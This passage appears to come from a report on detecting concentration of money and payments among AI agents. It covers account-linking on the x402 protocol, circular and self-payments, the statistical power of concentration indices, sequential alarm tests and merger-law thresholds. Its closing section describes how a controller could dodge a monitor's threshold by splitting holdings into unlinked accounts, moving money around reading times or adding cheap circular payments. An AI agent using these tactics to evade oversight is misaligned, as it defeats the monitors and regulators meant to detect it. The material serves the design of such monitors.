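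The tail index α changes only if larger holders split more than smaller ones. If everyone in the tail uses five equal accounts, all balances shrink by the same factor and α stays the same. But suppose a holder with 100 times as much money as another uses ten times as many accounts, each ten times as large. A true α of 1.5 then appears as 2. In general, if the number of accounts grows as holdings to the power θ (with θ below both 1 and α), the accounts have a tail index of

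(α − θ)/(1 − θ),

which is higher than α whenever α is above 1. Splitting of this kind makes the tail look lighter than it is.

Splitting a balance across accounts can also hide a size advantage. Suppose the tenth agent's $110 grows by 20 per cent while the other agents' balances grow by 5 per cent. The growth–size slope β is 1.06 when balances are counted by agent, but no regression can relate growth to size when they are counted by account, because every account starts with $10.

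Splitting an account in the middle of a period distorts the estimate more. If no agent earns or loses money, but the tenth agent moves $100 into ten new accounts, its original account shrinks from $110 to $10. The regression leaves out the new accounts because they had no starting balance, so it estimates β as 0 instead of 1.

### Merging accounts that belong to different people

The opposite error is to treat a custodian, a company that keeps money for its customers, as a single holder. Suppose 1,000 agents have $100 each in one custodian's wallet, and 100 other agents have $1,000 each in their own wallets. If the custodian counts as one holder, the HHI is 0.2525, equivalent to about four equal holders. If each agent counts separately, it is 0.00275, equivalent to about 364.

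The exchanges on Bitcoin's rich list raise the same problem. A custodian matters for some purposes because it could freeze or lose all the money at once, but it isn't the controller if its customers' agents decide what to buy.

### Linking the payers on Base

The most thorough attempt to group agents' accounts is *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examines payments made through the x402 protocol on the Base network from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The protocol lets software pay for a web request. A server answers the request with a price, and the paying program signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, usually USDC. A company called a facilitator then sends the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

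Base doesn't mark payments as x402, so the researchers counted a transfer only if it left the record that USDC creates for a signed authorisation and came from one of 129 relay accounts belonging to 30 known facilitators. The first condition alone admits $772 million of transfers. Counting everything sent by any account that ever relayed such a payment gives $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402. Applying both conditions leaves 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents.

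There were 491,587 paying accounts and 116,781 receiving ones. The Gini coefficient was 0.987 for the number of payments each payer made, 0.998 for the number each recipient received, and 0.989 for the value each payer sent. These figures were so close to the maximum of 1 that grouping accounts could raise them only slightly.

Ling and colleagues linked accounts if they shared a funder, often one that had sent every account an identical amount, or if a batch of them had addresses with the same unusual ending, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They counted a shared funder only if nearly all the accounts it funded belonged to one set of payers and the account they paid. They excluded exchanges and other services that fund accounts all over the network, since otherwise all of an exchange's customers would have been grouped together.

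The smallest number of payers that together made more than half of all payments was 112 when counted by account, but three when counted by operator. An operator called lnpay accounted for 23.1 per cent of payments, another called t54 for 21.7 per cent, and a group of wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 for 20.1 per cent.

The last of these groupings is the least certain. Three wallets made almost all of the self-payments, and they were first funded from two different exchanges. The clearest sign of common control is that all three stopped within two seconds of each other. The result holds even if each wallet had its own controller, because the busiest would still have made at least 6.6 per cent of all payments, enough to bring its combined share with lnpay and t54 above half.

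### Relay accounts that looked like competitors

Facilitators also use many accounts. The 129 relay accounts had an HHI of 292 on the 10,000-point scale, about what 34 equal-sized competitors would have. But the accounts ranked fourth to twelfth each carried between 3.24 and 3.26 per cent of payments. Nine independent companies would be very unlikely to have such similar shares, and Ling and colleagues infer that one operator was spreading its traffic evenly.

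Assigning all 129 accounts to the dominant facilitator overstates concentration. The paper's appendix lists 40 under Coinbase, with 63.5 per cent of payments, and the other 89 under 29 other facilitators. Grouping the accounts this way gives an HHI of about 4,445, equivalent to between two and three equal competitors. That is still fifteen times the HHI when each account is counted separately.

*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), a later investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found a similar pattern. In the summer of 2026, twenty wallets relayed nine in ten payments on Base, and a single wallet had funded all twenty in nearly identical instalments. Bitquery could not identify the owner. The one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator had relayed nothing on Base in that period, so a monitor that relied on public labels would have missed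 all twenty wallets.

Funding records can be misleading as well. Bitquery found that almost every apparent funder of these wallets was fake. Scammers had created counterfeit stablecoins and sent them from addresses that closely resembled real ones. Linking accounts by funder therefore requires checking the full address and the token, or a scammer's worthless transfer could lead to unrelated accounts being grouped together.

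### Fictitious and internal payments

Once accounts are in groups, a monitor can check whether money leaves the group. Ling and colleagues sorted the payments into three classes:

| Class | Rule | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An account pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
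| Unattributed | The payment reaches an account outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments were self-payments. The rest came from four closed groups. In each group, a funder sent money to many wallets, which then paid a central account. The central accounts moved $779,489, all of it within their own groups.

The largest internal group was lnpay's. Its funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central account. That account received $415,765 and returned 98.3 per cent of it to the funder. The remaining $6,917 left the group, so these payments count as internal rather than fictitious.

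The wallets in lnpay's fleet took in $1,261,430 through x402, but only $314 came from outside the fleet. A monitor that counted all receipts as earnings would make the fleet look like a large business. The payments to the central account would also look like customers choosing a seller that was already busy in an estimate of the attachment exponent γ.

Circular payments are cheap to produce because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $355,583 in fees, and a second estimate, from a broader sample, is $142,996. Operators also have reasons to produce circular payments, because public rankings list services by number of payments and the promoters of some crypto tokens point to high payment counts. The daily number of payments had its largest lasting fall when the main facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January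 2026, but some large fleets were shutting down at about the same time, so the fee may not have caused all of the fall.

These campaigns also moved the Gini for payments per payer, which was 0.99 in the last quarter of 2025, 0.93 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.97 in the second. A few operators had switched their fleets off and on, and the number of active payers had fallen from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January. Someone watching only the index might have concluded that concentration among agents had eased and then returned.

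### How much activity is independent

Ling and colleagues put the value of independent activity between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything that isn't provably fictitious, and would fall to $12.8 million without the internal payments. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a service advertised in Coinbase's x402 catalogue.

The upper figure is more secure because a payment from an account to itself can't be a sale to an outsider. The lower figure depends on the assumption that the advertised services and their payers are unrelated, and the researchers accept that failing to find a link doesn't prove there is none. True independent revenue at those services could therefore be below $187,861, although sellers outside the catalogue could easily make up the difference.

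The internal class is also uncertain because shared funding doesn't prove shared control. A company that runs wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one treasury. If those customers buy a real service from the same company, their payments look much like lnpay's. The researchers therefore say only that such payments aren't evidence of independent demand, and don't accuse the operators of faking anything.

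They also tested how much the result depends on shared funding alone. There is further evidence against each of the three largest internal groups. At lnpay, money was returned to the funder. In the group that includes t54, 70 per cent of payers made their first payment on the same day. In the third, the central account got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer. If every group without such evidence is really independent, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85 to 72 per cent.

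Payers' behaviour is weaker evidence of manufactured traffic than the path of the money. Payers of advertised services usually had a clear daily rhythm, while payers in the linked groups were almost equally active at all hours, but a genuine agent can work all night too. Ling and colleagues trained a model on payers that seven people had classified by their behaviour, and it flagged 88 per cent of the payers in the unattributed class as resembling manufactured traffic. This figure is a poor basis for removing payments because the seven judges may have expected real customers to behave like people.

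All these results concern flows, which can be large even when holdings are small. If a controller moves the same $100 around a loop of its own accounts in 1,000 payments, the payments total $100,000, but the controller never has more than $100. The finding that three operators made half of the payments therefore doesn't mean that they hold half of agents' money. Measuring their share of holdings would require applying the same account groups to balances.

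### Why the published counts disagree

Other companies have published very different totals for x402. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis released its latest count on 14 October 2026 in *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) counts about 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September.

Chainalysis's count is close to the 136.7 million that Ling and colleagues found, but their data ended three months earlier. Base carried about 145,000 payments a day by their rule in the first half of 2026. At that pace their count would have reached about 151 million by the end of September, so Chainalysis must use a somewhat narrower rule or a different list of facilitators.

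Grigera Naón presents the Chainalysis total as a sign of rapid growth in agents' spending but does not mention removing self-payments or linked accounts. About 90 per cent of the active wallets that Chainalysis assessed received another deposit within 30 days, but an operator that keeps sending the same money back to its fleet would produce repeat deposits too. The median time from a wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, but scripts that fund a wallet and immediately start circular payments would also shorten it.

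TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis firm, tried to exclude artificial payments. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, starts with 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. This differs from the other totals mainly because it covers more networks. Ling and colleagues also found 49.5 million payments worth $9 million on Solana, using a looser rule because Solana keeps no record of signed authorisations. With Base included, their total is 186.2 million payments worth $53.2 million.

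Hodge then removes self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This leaves $25.6 million, or 49 per cent of the value, close to the 46 per cent that Ling and colleagues could not show to be fictitious. The two percentages are close partly by chance, because the methods remove different payments. TRM's filters would exclude an honest seller with nine customers. They would also miss lnpay's central account, which had 337 payers, unless a further check linked those payers.

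TRM also uses two tests to judge whether the payer is an AI agent, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. The loose test requires payments that average less than a dollar and vary in amount. The strict test also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. Of the remaining $25.6 million, about $1.9 million (7.5 per cent) passes the loose test and about $150,000 (0.6 per cent) passes the strict one.

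Hodge acknowledges that the tests could miss agents that buy one service repeatedly at a fixed price. Varying prices aren't strong evidence of an agent either. Bitquery describes a wallet on Base that paid a single recipient 13.2 million times in 52 days at 183,820 different prices. The recipient sent only six payments in that time. The wallet may be a busy agent with one supplier, or both accounts may belong to the same controller, and the amounts alone aren't enough to tell which.

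| Count | Networks and period | What it includes | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | Signed authorisations sent by known facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | Base, to September 2026 | x402 payments | 138.5 million | not given |
| TRM Labs, in Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | All payments through known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
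| Bitquery | Five networks, August 2026 only | Every signed authorisation, with or without x402 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery's dollar total is high because a single contract that moves coins between blockchains accounts for 88 per cent of it. At the low end, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an "adjusted volume" of $15 million over 109.6 million x402 transactions. The data company Dune makes no such adjustment in its labels, and classes agentic payments with high confidence as commerce between businesses. Anyone who used that label to calculate receipts from outsiders could count an operator's payments to itself as sales.

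The choice of rule can reverse the result. On Solana, Ling and colleagues found that one account received 64.5 per cent of payments and that 57 per cent of payers got their first money from the same funder. Bitquery, however, describes Solana as the network that looks most like a real market, with no seller above 5.4 per cent. Bitquery looked at single days and counted every payment of a cent or less whose network fee someone else had paid. That count includes spam and payments unrelated to x402, which could make sellers look more numerous and equal than they are. The market may also have changed since June, but confirming that would require counting by the same rule in both periods.

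### Reporting at three levels

A monitor should report every index separately by account, by linked group and by controller. It forms linked groups from public evidence, such as accounts sharing a funder and money returning to that funder. It identifies controllers from identity records that providers or regulators hold. These records can add links that the public evidence missed and correct false ones.

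In the example with twenty accounts of $10 each, suppose public evidence links eight of the large agent's eleven accounts and identity records link all eleven.

| Level | Holders | Gini | HHI | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Linked group | 13 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 40% |
| Controller | 10 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 55% |

The total is $200 at every level, so the differences come from the grouping. A large gap between the first two rows means that splitting holdings across accounts substantially changes the result, so the account-level figures are unsafe to use alone. Where the controller of a large account is unknown, the monitor can calculate the index twice, once with that account separate and once with it merged into the most likely group, and publish both results. The monitor should do the same for custodians until they report their customers' balances.

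Outside receipts need separate totals for each account and each controller, because a transfer between two accounts under the same controller counts as a receipt for the receiving account but not for the controller.

A monitor should also apply newly discovered links to old records. If it discovers in June that two holders with 20 and 15 per cent of the money have the same controller, the controller-level HHI rises by 0.06. Unless the monitor recalculates the earlier months with the same link, this discovery will look like a sudden rise in concentration.

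## How soon each statistic could raise an alarm

A monitor that has grouped every account correctly still has to decide how much change is enough to act on. In the example below, the monitor can usually distinguish a size advantage from luck after one month using the growth–size slope, but would need more than a year using some other statistics.

### Two hundred agents with a small size advantage

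Suppose a monitor follows 200 agents whose log holdings have a standard deviation s of 1. Luck changes each balance by about 10 per cent a month (σ = 0.1), and larger agents grow slightly faster, with a true growth–size slope β of 1.02. An agent with 100 times as much money as another typically outgrows it by about 10 per cent over the next month, because 100^0.02 is about 1.10. After a year, the larger agent typically has about 344 times as much as the smaller one.

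One month of records gives an estimate of β with a standard error of

σ/(s√n) = 0.1/(1 × √200) ≈ 0.007.

The true slope β is 1.02, which is 2.8 standard errors above 1. A two-sided test of whether β differs from 1, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the advantage.

The level of concentration changes more slowly. The variance of log holdings follows s²(next) = β²s² + σ², and the Gini can be calculated from s if holdings are lognormal.

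| | Start | After 1 month | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log variance with the size advantage | 1 | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| Log variance with luck alone | 1 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Gini with the size advantage | 0.520 | 0.531 | 0.65 |
| Gini with luck alone | 0.520 | 0.523 | 0.55 |

After a month, the size advantage has added less than 0.01 to the Gini coefficient. The increase is obvious after a year, but by then the richest agents are far ahead.

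### The same agents or new ones

The log variance is nearly as informative as β if the monitor measures it among the same agents both times. The size advantage adds 0.040 to it in a month, and the standard error of the change is about 2σs/√n, or 0.014, so the signal is again 2.8 standard errors. Both statistics depend on whether the agents that started large happened to grow. But the monitor needs to know σ to subtract the 0.01 that luck adds to the log variance.

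Now suppose the monitor can't follow the same agents and draws a new random sample of 200 from a much larger population each month. Each sample's log variance has a standard error of about s²√(2/n), or 0.1, because one sample may include more very rich or very poor agents than another. The difference between two samples' log variances has a standard error of about 0.145, more than three times the signal of 0.040. The chance of detecting the advantage falls to 6 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate. Restoring it to 80 per cent would take about 20,000 agents in each sample.

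The table gives rough times until a single test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the advantage.

| Statistic | Same 200 agents | Two separate samples of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth–size slope β | 1 month | impossible |
| Log variance s² | 1 month | about 9 months |
| Gini index | 2 to 3 months | more than a year |
| Herfindahl index | most of a year | more than a year |
| Tail index α, from the top 20 agents | more than a year | more than a year |

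Following the same agents therefore matters more than choosing between the log variance and the Gini. The Herfindahl index (HHI) is slow to raise an alarm even with a panel. It squares each share, so a good or bad month for a few rich agents can outweigh the pattern among the rest.

The tail index α would be slow to raise an alarm because it uses few agents. The estimate for the top tenth would fall from about 2.1 to 1.6 over the year, compared with 2.0 under luck alone. Detecting that difference in separate samples would take about 340 large holders in each, but the top tenth of 200 agents is only 20. Turnover among the top ten uses even fewer.

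Payment records could give an earlier warning than β. If balances grow by 5 per cent a month and agents spend nothing, a β of 1.02 corresponds to an attachment exponent γ of about 1.4. Roughly 50 to 70 independent payments of equal size would distinguish that γ from 1, and a busy platform might process that many within an hour. In practice the monitor would need more payments, because repeat purchases by one customer aren't independent, and it would first have to remove circular payments.

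β also has a blind spot. Its standard error grows as s shrinks, so it is almost useless when all agents hold similar amounts. At s = 0.1, the monitor would need 100 times as many observations as at s = 1. A new market in which all agents start equal therefore calls for comparing the Gini or the largest share with the chance benchmark.

Such a market can also concentrate faster than a monthly report could show. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 40-round betting market in which winners were paid from a common pool. The agent with the cleanest information ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the money in all five runs. If the agents started equal, its wealth relative to any rival's doubled about ten times, or once every four rounds. The cause was a lasting advantage in information rather than in size, but a monitor would have had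 only a few rounds to notice. How often a monitor takes readings should therefore depend on how often agents trade.

### Larger shocks

If luck changes balances by about 50 per cent a month instead of 10 per cent, the standard error of β is five times larger. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the same advantage then takes

(2.8 × 0.5/0.02)² = 4,900 agent-months,

which means 4,900 agents for one month or 200 agents for about two years. The wait would actually be closer to ten months for the 200 agents if none joined or left, because large shocks spread their balances apart and make β easier to estimate.

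The Gini coefficient would rise from 0.52 to about 0.90 in a year. Chance alone would raise it to 0.84, so someone who saw only the rise could easily attribute it to a size advantage when most of it was due to chance.

### Copies of one model

These calculations assume lognormal holdings, independent shocks, no entry or exit, and accurate balances. The results are sensitive to the last assumption. If temporary swings made up just 2 per cent of the measured log variance, they would lower the estimated β from 1.02 to about 1.00.

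The assumption that shocks are independent is also doubtful, since many agents may run on the same model and make the same mistakes. A shock that changes every balance by the same percentage doesn't change the estimated effect of size, because the regression's constant absorbs it. But if copies of one model hold similar amounts and gain or lose together, a good month for a model with rich copies looks like an advantage from holding more.

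Suppose the 200 agents consist of 20 copies of each of ten models, and the shocks of any two copies have a correlation of 0.3. If the copies of each model also hold equal amounts, the effective number of agents is

200/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 30.

The chance of detecting the advantage in one month falls from 80 to about 19 per cent. If the monitor doesn't know about the correlation and uses the ordinary standard error, its false-alarm rate rises from 5 to about 45 per cent. But if balances are unrelated to the model, the effective number stays close to 200. The monitor can check for the correlation by calculating standard errors that treat each model as one group, although ten is a small number of groups for that method.

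Agents may also copy one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment on music charts with populations built from 13 language models. The Gini coefficient of the market shares of 48 songs averaged 0.446 when agents chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence and 0.794 under strong influence. The experiment measured the popularity of songs rather than the money held by agents, but agents that copy each other's choices of supplier could concentrate payments in the same way.

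The researchers compared each influenced group with random samples of the same size from agents that had chosen independently, so that differences in sample size would not distort the result. A monitor can rarely observe how its own market would look if agents chose independently, so it has to simulate that market.

### A benchmark with entry and exit

The simplest chance benchmark follows a fixed set of agents, whose inequality keeps growing, but real agents come and go. Suppose 5 per cent of the 200 agents close each month at random, and the newcomers that replace them have the same average log balance as the rest and a log variance of 0.81. With shocks of 10 per cent, turnover cancels the effect of luck, and the Gini stays near 0.52 instead of rising to 0.55.

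Turnover also affects the tail index, as it does in the model of US incomes. Even if agents' growth stays the same, α can fall because they start closing later or rise because they start closing sooner. Runs of good or bad years also affect the index. Beare and Toda (2017), in *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, matched the observed exponent for the populations of Japanese municipalities only after they allowed for such runs by making growth depend on a changing state. A benchmark for agents should do the same.

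A monitor could build the benchmark in four steps:

1. Start with the agents' actual balances on the first date.
2. Each month, give every agent a random growth rate drawn from the observed ones, after removing any relationship between growth and size. Draw the copies of each model together, and draw several consecutive months at once, so that shared shocks and runs of luck remain.
3. Add newcomers on their actual launch dates with their actual starting balances, and remove agents at the observed overall rate, regardless of size.
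4. Repeat this thousands of times, and set the alarm at a level that only the chosen fraction of simulated histories reach.

The benchmark removes agents regardless of size, so large agents have no survival advantage in it. A second simulation using the actual closure rate at each size would show how much of any excess concentration comes from small agents failing more often.

The benchmark doesn't rule out lasting differences, which can change the Gini a lot. In the simulated economy that Wossnig describes, the Gini settled at about 0.44 when persistent returns varied little between households and at 0.75 when they varied more.

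The first weeks after launch may also be a poor guide to normal growth. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated Nepalese town and tracked every rupee. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between agents' initial and current wealth ranks was 0.964, so the leaders seemed fixed. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. In the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the Gini rose slightly for two weeks, then fell from about 0.67 to 0.64 by week 10 and levelled off. An alarm based on the first two weeks' trend would have indicated rising inequality just before it fell. Replacing the underlying model changed every measured outcome, so a benchmark may also need recalculating after a major model update.

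### Checking every month

If each monthly test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

Retesting all the accumulated data each month causes a smaller problem, because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still serious. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no real effect. When they checked each study up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below the usual 5 per cent threshold, 37.6 per cent of the studies produced a false positive.

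The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the twelve tests, or about 0.42 per cent each. In the example of 200 agents, this lowers the chance of detecting the advantage in the first month from 80 to just under 50 per cent. The chance of detecting it rises to about 73 per cent by the second month and 86 per cent by the third.

This remedy wastes information, because it ignores a run of months that each come close to the threshold. A *cumulative-sum* test (CUSUM) adds up such evidence. Each month, the monitor calculates how many times more probable the estimated slope is if β is 1.02 than if β is 1, and updates a score:

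score = this month's ratio × the larger of last month's score and 1.

In the example, the ratio is e^(400 × (estimate − 1.01)), so estimates above 1.01 raise the score and estimates below 1.01 lower it. Suppose the estimate is 1.013 for four consecutive months. No single estimate is far enough above 1 to pass the ordinary 5 per cent test, but the score rises to 3.3, 11, 37 and then 122.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) judge such alarms in *E-detectors* by the average time until a false alarm and the delay before detecting a real change. If the monitor has calculated the ratios correctly, a threshold of 120 guarantees an average of at least 120 months until a false alarm. If the true β is 1.02, the score has about a 40 per cent chance of passing 120 in the first month and an 80 per cent chance by the second. The monitor therefore accepts a delay of about a month to keep false alarms to at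 most one a decade on average.

The ratio depends on an accurate standard error for β, but shared shocks could make that standard error wrong. Shin and colleagues offer versions that need weaker assumptions and don't require independent observations. They applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no game's points difference exceeded 80. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

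*Always-valid* tests instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Patra and Jha explain them as bets against the claim that nothing is happening. If that claim is true, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A monitor that raises the alarm at $20 can therefore check any number of times with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. In their simulation with 100 checks, the false alarm rate was 2.2 per cent.

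The bettor keeps losing money while size gives no advantage, which delays the alarm if an advantage begins later. If the monitor in the example bets on a β of 1.02 and size gives no advantage for a year, the stake typically shrinks so much that a real advantage would then need about 13 months to bring it up to $20. CUSUM avoids this by never carrying forward a score below 1. *E-detectors*, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) also describes, avoid it by starting a new bet at each date and adding up the results. CUSUM and e-detectors are therefore better for a monitor that expects an advantage to begin at an unknown time.

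Frequent snapshots can also make evidence look stronger than it is. On the AITRAP platform, Lei and Lei found that the number of recorded events per reasoning step fell in all ten snapshots, with a p-value of 0.00008 if the snapshots were independent. But six of the ten came from a single day, and each value was very close to the one before. Lei and Lei therefore treat the p-value as a description of the trend rather than a confirmed result. Hourly readings of the Gini would have the same problem, since 24 readings a day provide little more information than one.

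### False alarms and missed ones

The right threshold depends on how common size advantages are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 platforms have the advantage in the example. One monthly test at the 5 per cent level would correctly flag about 8 of them. It would also falsely flag about 25 of the other 990 as having a slope above 1, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The stricter 0.42 per cent test would correctly flag about 5 platforms and falsely flag about 2.

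The stricter test is better if an alarm leads to frozen accounts or cancelled budgets. If it leads only to a request for more records, missing three real cases is probably worse than making 25 unnecessary requests. A monitor could therefore use a loose threshold to start an inquiry, then apply a strict one to data from later months before restricting anyone. The gap between agents would grow during the wait, but only modestly at first with a β of 1.02. After three months, a ratio of 100 between two agents would become about 133.

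### Borrowing cut-offs from merger law

Regulators already use fixed thresholds for the HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classes a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. The US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves either the market above 1,800 or the merged firm with a market share above 30 per cent. The Global Legal Post reports that the agencies decided to keep these 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration.

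The thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. In 2010 the agencies raised it to 2,500 and required a rise of 200 points, then returned to the original figures in 2023. A merger that raised the HHI by 150 points to 2,000 would not have triggered the presumption under the 2010 rules but would under the current ones.

These cut-offs work badly for populations of agents. The 200 agents in the example have an HHI of about 136 at the start and, in a typical case, no more than about 290 after a year. An alarm set at 1,800 would miss the whole year of accelerating concentration. A platform with five equal agents would set off the same alarm on its first day, with an HHI of 2,000. That may matter if the five compete to sell the same service, which is the situation merger law addresses, but it doesn't show that any of them is pulling ahead.

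The 100-point rise is also easy to reach by chance when one agent is large. Suppose an agent holds 42 per cent of the total and each of the others holds very little. If its balance grows by 10 per cent while the others stay the same, the HHI rises from about 1,764 to 1,966, which passes both thresholds. A gain of that size is ordinary when monthly shocks are 10 per cent.

Population size also affects whether a fixed Gini threshold raises an alarm. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) measured how unevenly agents shared the reasoning work in joint tasks. The Gini rose from 0.20 with 8 agents to 0.39 with 512, while the effective number of contributors rose from about 7 to 328. If that number is the usual 1/HHI, the HHI fell from about 1,420 to 31 points. A Gini threshold of 0.3 would flag only the 512-agent group, while an HHI threshold of 1,000 would flag only the 8-agent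 group.

Even when a threshold suits the population, the data may be too imprecise to show whether a statistic has crossed it. People discussing AITRAP used a Gini of 0.7 as a reference point. The Gini for activity was below 0.7 and the Gini for reasoning steps was above it, but both 95 per cent intervals included 0.7.

Procedure is probably the most useful part of merger law to copy. A merger that crosses a threshold is presumed to harm competition, but the companies can rebut that presumption with evidence. An agent's controller could likewise be allowed to show that a rise came from a one-off top-up, assets a custodian holds for its customers, or accounts linked by mistake.

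### Gaming a published threshold

A controller that knows the threshold can try to stay below it. If the limit is 30 per cent and it holds 32, it can move 3 per cent to an account that nobody has linked to it. It can also move money out just before each reading and bring it back afterwards. Before a period ends, it could shift money from its large accounts to its small ones, which makes small accounts appear to grow faster and lowers β. These methods fail if the monitor knows which accounts the controller holds and counts them together, but the controller could still avoid a reading on a known date by leaving money with someone it does not control.

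A controller can dilute its share of payments more cheaply than it can hide money. Ling and colleagues call the number of x402 payments a "Goodhart metric", after the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. Their estimate of network fees works out at about a quarter of a cent per payment. A controller responsible for 400,000 of a million payments could therefore cut its measured share from 40 to 20 per cent by adding a million circular payments between unlinked wallets. The fees would be about $2,600, which the facilitator may pay.

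Counts of competitors can also mislead. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services advertised on Base, but these led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. Two sites that generated listings from templates accounted for 77 per cent of the catalogue and had earned about $2,234 between them. If a rule relaxed the threshold in markets with many sellers, adding listings like these would relax it without adding much competition.

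Doubling total holdings takes real money, so a threshold based on holdings is harder to manipulate than one based on payments. The monitor has to take readings from all providers at the same moment, or a controller could move the same dollars between providers so that they are counted twice. The monitor can publish the threshold and the method but choose the reading times at random, so that a controller trying to hide money would have to keep it hidden all the time. An owner might also withdraw money from its agents and approve each purchase itself, which would remove the money from the count.
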